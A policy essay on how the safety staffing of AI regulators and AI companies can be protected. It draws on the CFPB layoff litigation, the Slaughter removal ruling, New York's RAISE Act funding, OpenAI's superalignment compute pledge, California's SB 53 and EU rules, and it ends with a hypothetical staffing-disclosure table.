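In April 2025 the administration sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 CFPB employees, which would have left about 200, according to WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*. Judge Amy Berman Jackson had already barred mass layoffs in March, after the employees' union sued. A three-judge appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but the full appeals court later agreed to rehear the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *D.C. circuit court grants en banc rehearing of CFPB layoff lawsuit* (2026).

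In March 2026 the administration proposed a smaller cut. In a memo defending it, the deputy director argued that the bureau could still meet its legal obligations and that recent reforms had made it much more efficient (Gradler 2026, in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*). Gradler also noted that the law lets the director "fix the number" of employees. This is a problem for the union, because Congress gave the bureau duties but never said how many people it needed to perform them.

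Reports of this plan give different percentages for the cut because they measure it from different dates. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* starts from roughly the early 2025 staffing level, and ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026) starts from the staffing level given in the plan. The last row below uses the headcount of 1,071 from American Banker's *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*.

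| Size of the cut | Starting number | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | about 1,700 | about 560 |
| 53% | 1,174 | 556 |
| 48% | 1,071 | 556 |

In June 2026, the full appeals court refused to let these layoffs begin and set no deadline for the district judge to reconsider the ban (Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*).

The court order stopped dismissals, but employees continued to leave. GAO found that 679 employees, almost 40 per cent, retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau closed its regional offices and told staff outside Washington to move there, though it has put the relocation on hold. American Banker said that most senior posts were vacant and that the staff were badly short of technical expertise.

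The bureau's work fell much further than its headcount. It closed 83 per cent of its examinations in progress and withdrew or dismissed 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It has started one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 per year previously. Its leaders chose most of this reduction, and say they are reducing the burden on business and respecting the limits of the law. Some of the damage comes from lost staff. FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says* reports that an inspector general linked the departures to weaker computer security and found that only one person kept the inventory of the bureau's data. The bureau replied that it had suffered no major breach and had removed many vulnerabilities.

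In early December 2026 the ban on layoffs remains in force. National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) explains that the union and the bureau agreed in July to pause the case until the Senate confirms a new director or until 3 January 2027, whichever comes first. The nominee, Brian Johnson, would have 60 days to review the plan and promised senators "an open mind about staffing levels", according to Banking Dive. A Senate committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 in September (Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026)), but on 1 December GAO still described the bureau as waiting for a confirmed director. Mark Paoletta has been acting director since August.

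In September, a House committee also approved a bill that would make the bureau depend on yearly appropriations (National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations* (2026)). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the bill will probably die unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January.

### Who can dismiss commissioners and career staff

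For most of a century, Congress could also protect the leaders of some agencies from being fired. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Congress gave members of many other commissions similar protection. A commissioner with a secure job could vote against a reorganisation and tell Congress how it would affect the staff.

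That protection has mostly gone. Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic Federal Trade Commissioner, in March 2025, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled the 1935 decision, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The reasoning extends well beyond the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) links the ruling to other agencies where Trump had removed Democratic members, including the CPSC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

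The Federal Reserve is the main exception. Chief Justice John Roberts gave it as an example of an office that does not necessarily hold executive power, and the court allowed Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, to stay in her post while her case continues. Congress would struggle to describe an AI regulator as non-executive if it could demand documents and impose fines. A federal AI commission could still have members from both parties, but the president could fire them at will. The ruling interprets the federal constitution's division of powers, so it does not stop a state from protecting the members of its own commission.

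Once a career employee has completed a probationary period, usually a year, a manager who wants to dismiss them has to give reasons and notice, and the employee can appeal to a board outside the agency. These protections slow down dismissals for political reasons and for incompetence. GAO found in 2015 that removing a poor performer commonly took six months to a year, and sometimes longer. Most of the AI testing centre's staff did not yet have these protections in February 2025.

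Civil service law can also hinder a union that sues to stop layoffs. The panel that sided with the administration over the CFPB reasoned that employees who lose their jobs must use the special procedures in that law and cannot start in an ordinary court. Those procedures suit individual grievances but are too slow to save an agency that might lose most of its staff in a week.

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, issued a rule that weakened protection for some career staff by creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for posts that influence policy. People in these posts have different notice and appeal rights from other civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that opposes the rule, puts the number affected at about 50,000, or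 2 per cent of the workforce, in *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026). Unions and an environmental group challenged the rule in court in March.

The administration justifies the rule by saying that career officials have resisted the president's policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026). Some officials surely do, and B. Dan Wood's monthly enforcement figures suggest that the EPA's staff did in 1981. OPM (2026) says the bans on political discrimination and on retaliation against whistleblowers still apply. But agencies, rather than an independent office, will now enforce those bans for these posts, so an employee who reports a superior's misconduct may have to rely on that superior's colleagues for protection.

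In an AI office, the rule would matter most for the people who write guidance and decide which findings reach ministers or the public. An engineer who only runs tests has a better case for being exempt. These roles are hard to separate in a small office where the same person often does both.

### Duties that outsiders can enforce

American courts will order an agency to take a specific step that a law requires, but they rarely order it to do its general job better. How much protection a legal duty provides therefore depends on its wording. For example, a judge could enforce a requirement that an AI office publish an evaluation of each registered developer by 1 March, but would find almost nothing to enforce in a duty to "monitor advanced models".

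Congress has sometimes authorized such lawsuits explicitly. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets any person sue the head of the EPA for failing to perform a duty the law requires. Environmental groups have used it ever since to make the agency issue overdue standards, including under administrations that did not want to issue them. The community groups' lawsuit over the CFPB's funding worked in much the same way, although it relied on general administrative law. It succeeded because requesting money is a specific act, so a court can tell whether an official has done it.

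No comparable rule set how many examinations or enforcement cases the CFPB had to complete, so its leaders could stop most of them without obviously breaking the law. The bureau must report to Congress twice a year, and in its October 2026 report it disclosed the single new enforcement case and the closure of about 40 per cent of pending investigations (National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026)). Reporting requirements make it harder for an agency to hide a decline, although they cannot force it to hire anyone.

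An agency can also comply while revealing little. GAO complained that the CFPB had not answered its questions about supervision. When auditors asked how the bureau handled complaint data, it referred them to "publicly available information", according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). The bureau's lawyer called GAO's remarks on this misleading.

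A drawback of enforceable deadlines is that judges and plaintiffs end up deciding what staff work on. In November 2000 the Fish and Wildlife Service announced that it would stop most new listings of endangered species because court-ordered work on habitats had used up the money. As Paul Portney observed of the EPA, Congress can easily set more deadlines than an agency has people to meet. When that happens, a lawsuit changes which work staff do first but doesn't reduce the backlog.

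To sue in federal court, a person must also show a concrete injury of their own. Someone who lives beside a polluting factory can usually do so, but a citizen would find it much harder if an AI office failed to test a model that has not yet harmed anyone. A duty to publish partly solves this problem, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1998 that voters can suffer an injury when an agency denies them information a law entitles them to. The American AI testing centre has no such duty, which is one reason nobody could easily challenge the order to stop publishing its assessments.

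### Supporters who have something to lose

Protecting a regulator's staff depends on people who will bring lawsuits and defend its budget. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines why some American reforms last while others unravel after the public stops paying attention. His cases are mostly reforms that benefit nearly everyone a little and harm some organised group a lot. Passing the law does less to secure such a reform than its supporters expect. A reform tends to last if it breaks up the arrangements its opponents used and if companies or other groups then invest in the new ones.

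Airline deregulation is one of the reforms the book counts as a success. In 1978 Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes, and at the end of 1984 it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled them. Airlines that wanted protection from competitors no longer had an agency to ask for it, and the surviving companies had rebuilt their networks around the new rules. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was less successful. It closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but loopholes gradually returned because Congress remained free to add them and hardly anyone had organised their business around a simple tax code.

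Patashnik writes about policies, so applying his idea to staff numbers extends it slightly. Drug and device companies schedule factories, advertising and share offerings around the date of an FDA decision, so they notice within weeks when the agency loses reviewers. That is presumably why AdvaMed protested so fast. Hardly any lender loses money when the CFPB has too few examiners. The bureau's defenders are a staff union and consumer groups, which can win in court but have less influence over a hostile president. The IRS's multi-year money had almost no organised defenders, since businesses don't depend on being audited.

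Companies therefore support a regulator most reliably when they need something from it. If a developer had to obtain a government test result before selling a model, a shortage of testers would delay the launch, so the developer would ask for more of them. A developer that only has to send in reports isn't harmed by a shortage of staff to read them, and may even prefer it.

### New York's AI office

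New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks and submit regular assessments of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department administers the act through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

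Large developers must register with DIGIT and "pay assessments", according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes these assessments as proportional charges that fund the office's operations. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of its affiliates. The department already charges virtual-currency firms for the cost of regulating them, which state law has required since 2022, as Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* shows.

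The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports that the state's budget includes an initial $10.4 million to carry out the act, for computer systems and for building a team. It also reports that officials have not said how large the office will be. If half the money went to staff at $200,000 each, it would pay for 26 people. By late September, DIGIT had made its first full-time appointment, deputy director Marc Gilman, and was using other staff from the department while it recruited.

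Developers could easily afford the charge. If eight companies shared $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million, which is about a quarter of 1 per cent of revenue for a company that only just qualified and would be trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI. The small number of payers is a bigger worry, because each would provide an eighth of the budget.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American regulator that operated from 1989 to 2011, was funded by fees from the savings and loan lenders it oversaw. Senate investigators reported in 2010 that one lender, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Examiners found hundreds of serious faults at Washington Mutual over several years, but their superiors did little about them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress then abolished the office.

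Part of the problem was that a lender could move to a different regulator and take its fees with it. New York's act makes this harder because it covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). A developer would have to give up its New York customers to escape the act. The legislature could reduce the risk further by setting the office's budget first and then dividing the cost among companies, so that no company's payment depends on its relationship with the office.

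The reports of the act do not mention a trigger like the FDA's. If the act has none, the state could use the charges to replace its own money and leave the office no bigger. The charges also do not require the governor to fill DIGIT's posts.

New York also spreads the risk of cuts to DIGIT by involving other bodies. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, set up a separate unit in November to enforce the act. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who underfunded DIGIT could not also stop her from suing a developer, though she would have less information. The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate models independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks (The Paypers' *New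 York RAISE Act* (2026)).

The main threat to the office is probably a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Such a law could remove DIGIT's duties no matter how much developers paid to fund the office. The draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden many state AI laws.

### Proposals elsewhere

California nearly tried fees first, in an early version of its bill SB 1047 that would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers enough to cover its costs. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the rest of the bill the next month. California's later law, SB 53, requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits, and the RAISE Act 2.0 bill would add yearly outside audits and daily fines in New York (PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines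 for AI Safety Violations*). Such audits give auditing firms a direct interest in keeping the law, the sort of support Patashnik describes, though these firms would have less interest in keeping a large public staff.

The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervision under the Digital Services Act, of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, sets no such fee for developers of general-purpose models, so the European AI Office depends on the Commission's budget. Meta and TikTok sued over the platform fee, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, charges large online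 services for its work on online safety, but taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute.

### Whether governments should be free to shrink agencies

All these protections make it harder for a newly elected government to do what it promised. In the Slaughter case, Roberts argued that the president must be able to remove officials who use the president's power, because voters can hold only the president responsible (quoted in Texas Standard). Justice Samuel Alito raised a related objection about money in his 2024 dissent from the ruling on the CFPB, writing that the bureau could "bankroll its own agenda". The protections also shield an agency that wastes money or treats companies unfairly just as well as they shield a good one. And AI is changing so fast that an office designed in 2026 may be poorly suited to its work by 2030.

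The CFPB's funding arrangement did not stop Congress from passing a law in 2025 that nearly halved the bureau's funding cap. But the courts prevented the administration from closing most of the bureau while the law creating it remained in force. Both the president and Congress have a claim to speak for voters, and after the November elections they will probably disagree about the bureau. Requiring a new law before an agency can shrink leaves the decision with elected politicians, but favours those who want to keep the agency as it is.

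An expiry date is a reasonable compromise. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, most recently in 2022, so each new majority gets a chance to change or end them. But the FDA negotiates its promises with the drug industry before each renewal, and it needs the talks to succeed because most of its drug reviewers' pay depends on them. Since 2007 the law has also required the FDA to consult patients and consumer groups, but they have less leverage. New York would face the same difficulty, and it would be negotiating with only a handful of companies.

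## Rules and commitments that hold a company to its safety staffing

Courts and legislatures can protect a regulator's staff, but a company's safety staff depend mostly on their employer's promises. These range from a sentence in a blog post to documents that a state can enforce, and none specifies how many safety staff the company must employ.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described the new Superalignment team as the main bet, but said many teams would contribute.

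OpenAI closed the Superalignment team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more chips between budgets, but its leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. The sources are anonymous, but their accounts agree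 with what Jan Leike said publicly when he resigned.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant either 20 per cent or 5 per cent in each of the four years.

For example, a hypothetical company has 10,000 chips when it makes the pledge, and its supply doubles every year, reaching 80,000 in the fourth year. Over the four years it has 150,000 chip-years of computing power, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

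| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years for safety | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all computing power, every year | 30,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the original 10,000 chips, every year | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original 10,000 chips, every year | 2,000 | 1.3% |

Safety researchers would get fifteen times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Kahn's source mentioned another possible schedule, with 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. That schedule would be consistent even with the share the *New Yorker* reported.

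The promise also changed as OpenAI repeated it. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked the company whether it would honour the figure and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), but does not seem to have given the actual percentage. Altman then described the commitment in a post as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). That wording could include work to stop people misusing ChatGPT, which the 2023 announcement had treated as separate from the new team's work.

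The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say that it has time. It may also be able to comply easily. If its computing power has more than quadrupled since July 2023, the 5 to 10 per cent it reportedly gave to safety in 2026 is already more than a fifth of the computing power it had then. The pledge would have been firmer if OpenAI had promised a named team a set number of chip-hours each quarter and let an outsider check the records.

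### Committees, trustees and scaling policies

OpenAI made more detailed commitments in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), written by staff of two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, checks each concession.

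The most useful concession concerns the safety and security committee, which is now part of the nonprofit's board and can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody at OpenAI had resisted. This is decent evidence that the committee's power is real, although Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted and OpenAI has not published the committee's decisions.

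OpenAI must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The contract that covers this is secret. The committee's members are part-time, and the advocacy groups found no sign that it has any staff of its own. The concessions don't set a size or budget for OpenAI's safety teams. The groups wanted OpenAI's first annual report to the public, due in the autumn of 2026, to give specific numbers for the committee's money, staff and access to models, so that outsiders could follow them from year to year.

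Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, which lets them influence who runs Anthropic but gives them no direct say over the safety budget. The founders now hold most of the voting power, and nobody has tested what the trustees could do if the founders opposed them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable, comes closer to covering staffing. The 2024 version made one officer responsible for approving training and release decisions and for making sure the work had enough resources, but it did not define "enough". The company can also rewrite the policy. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one developer would do little good if the others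 carried on.

Both companies have given somebody the power to delay a model, but neither has fixed the number of safety staff. Neither seems to have put safety funding outside the control of the executives who build the models. NASA did this after the Columbia shuttle accident by creating a separately funded centre.

### What California requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, turns some company promises into legal duties. It requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company goes about "instituting internal governance practices", which is the closest the act comes to a staffing rule. The act sets no headcount, budget or qualifications.

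Because the state enforces whatever the company has written, a vague framework carries less legal risk for the company than a precise one. A developer that promised to keep ten specialists in biological weapons would break the law by letting the team fall to six. If it promised only "appropriate expertise", it could probably do the same legally.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests this incentive is real. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI risks penalties for breaking the newer framework. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework is narrower and leaves out the older one's rule that a staff advisory group decides whether safeguards are good enough.

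A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes.

The act does more to protect whistleblowers. It covers employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a serious danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee proves that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

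These rules protect individuals from retaliation, so they don't apply when a company disperses a whole team to save money. They cover only reports to the authorities, to managers and to colleagues who can investigate the problem. An employee who reports the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR gets no protection from this part of the act, which matters after the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026.

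### Changes to state law, and the threat from Washington

California added to these rules in September 2026. One new law sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and another creates a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Governor Gavin Newsom also told two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their frameworks (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). As of early December, California does not seem to have amended SB 53 itself.

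California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI under older laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, in a case filed on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order it to change how it works and give up profits (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI answered that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

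A court order or a settlement could go much further than SB 53. When Facebook settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, it agreed to appoint compliance officers whom only a board committee, not the chief executive, could remove. California could ask for similar protection for OpenAI's safety staff, though reports of the suit don't show that it has.

A federal law could override SB 53, but none had done so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. The most relevant bill is Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish plans for severe risks and submit to outside verification. Trahan's office said the bill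 would move the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The bill would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A state rule that made companies publish their safety staffing might well count as risk transparency. But in November Trahan proposed a version that would allow stricter state laws, and it has a better chance than it would have had in the summer because Democrats control the House from January.

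### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, deals with resources more directly. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it meets its mandatory duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

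Under that chapter, a company must decide who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking the gravest risks, from the board down to the teams that do the work. The board must see that these people have staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate" to the risks. A team that lacked computing power today, as Superalignment did, could cite this rule. Under an appendix, companies should also have enough staff to run evaluations properly, and about 20 working days counts as adequate time for most evaluations. That figure provides a benchmark when companies are accused of finishing tests in days.

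Under the chapter, companies should also remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and should not retaliate against anyone who reports a grave risk to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

The European AI Office still has to judge what counts as "appropriate". It could ask a company for its safety headcount and computing budget over three years and demand an explanation for any fall. It does not seem to have done this in its first requests for information, in August. Its two main enforcement units have 71 people, so it may be putting more urgent questions first.

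### Protected jobs in other industries

European law has protected certain jobs inside companies for years. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and checks that the organisation follows it. Article 38 requires the employer to provide the "resources necessary" for the job. It also forbids the employer to tell the officer how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

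In 2018 the German engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer about six months after she joined, because it was reorganising and giving her work to an outside firm. Article 38 of the GDPR alone might have allowed this, since it only forbids dismissing an officer for doing the job. German law requires a serious reason for any dismissal. In 2022 the EU's highest court allowed Germany to keep that stricter rule, provided it did not undermine the GDPR's aims, and Germany's federal labour court then ruled that the dismissal was void. AI companies also usually end safety teams through a reorganisation, so a ban on retaliation alone would rarely protect those teams.

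The evidence on whether Article 38 works is mixed. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities questioned organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board's January 2024 summary was encouraging overall, and most officers said they had the skills they needed and worked without instructions. But the authorities also found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no real access to top management. The answers were self-reported, and the survey did not measure whether personal data was any safer. Regulators have punished some breaches. In 2022 Berlin's authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer was supposed to check decisions he had made as a manager of other companies in the group.

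An investment firm in the EU must keep a permanent compliance function, the staff who check that the firm obeys financial law, and give it the necessary authority, resources and expertise. Compliance staff should not monitor services they help to provide, and their pay must not compromise their objectivity, though small firms can get exemptions from both conditions. Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority say that when the business grows significantly, the compliance function should grow as needed. The firm should consult its compliance officer before setting the function's budget, and should record and explain in writing any significant cut to it.

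An AI company could easily copy the rule that requires a written explanation for staffing cuts. Managers can still shrink a team for good reasons, but someone has to sign a document that a regulator can read after an accident.

There is little direct evidence that compliance functions prevent harm. In the best related study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with high scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Cautious banks may choose both safer loans and stronger risk officers, so the study does not prove that the officers caused the better results.

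A company can also have staff for a function and still fail at it. Danske Bank had staff whose job was to prevent money laundering, but between 2007 and 2015 around €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the accounts of foreign customers at its Estonian branch. An employee's internal warning in 2013 did not stop the transactions.

### What a staffing disclosure could show

An AI company could make cuts to its safety staff visible by publishing its staffing figures every year, even if no rule sets how many people it must employ.

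| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| Safety staff, full-time and part-time | 200 | 240 |
| Full-time on safety | 150 | 110 |
| Part-time on safety, averaging a fifth of their time | 50 | 130 |
| Safety staff in full-time equivalents | 160 | 136 |
| Computing power used for safety, in chip-years | 400 | 900 |
| Share of all computing power | 4% | 3% |
| Models released | 5 | 9 |
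| Typical working days for tests before release | 25 | 12 |

It would add a note on staff movements. During the second year, 30 full-time safety staff left the company, 40 moved to other work and 30 joined. Ten part-timers left, and the company began to count 90 engineers in product groups as part-time safety staff.

The company could say in a press release that its safety staff had grown by a fifth. The other rows show that full-time staff fell by 27 per cent and that the company had 15 full-time equivalents for each model it released, down from 32. Computing power for safety more than doubled but fell as a share of the total, so a reader needs both figures. The staff cut may have been reasonable if better software replaced the missing people, but the halved testing time would be a good reason to ask whether it did.

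Companies would object that such figures could show rivals what they are working on. The concern is fair for a group of three specialists, whom a competitor might try to recruit, but company-wide totals reveal little. Collecting them would also take little work for a business that already tracks its payroll and chips.

### Relabelling

A more serious objection is that any headcount rule rewards companies for changing job titles. Suppose a law required 5 per cent of employees to work on safety. The invented company would pass in its second year, with 240 of its 4,200 employees, or 5.7 per cent, counted as safety staff, even though its full-time safety staff had dropped to 2.6 per cent. It could raise that share further by counting content moderators or ordinary security engineers. The disagreement over Glass.ai's estimate, in which Anthropic argues that all its main teams do safety work, shows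 how broadly a company could define safety work. A quota would also encourage a company to hire cheap beginners instead of a few experienced people, and to keep jobs that software could do.

These are good arguments against a quota but weaker ones against disclosure. A company that only has to publish its numbers still wants them to look good, but it gains less by inflating them if it must also list the jobs it has reclassified. An auditor could pick 30 of the 130 part-timers at random and ask what they had done in the past month. If 12 had done no safety work, about 50 of the 130 probably should not be on the list.

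California's new register of auditors could supply people to make such checks. SB 53 would give their findings some force if a company put its staffing figures in its framework, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows that framework. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that honestly used a loose definition of safety work might escape a penalty. The definition therefore has to be set before the first count, preferably by somebody other than the company.
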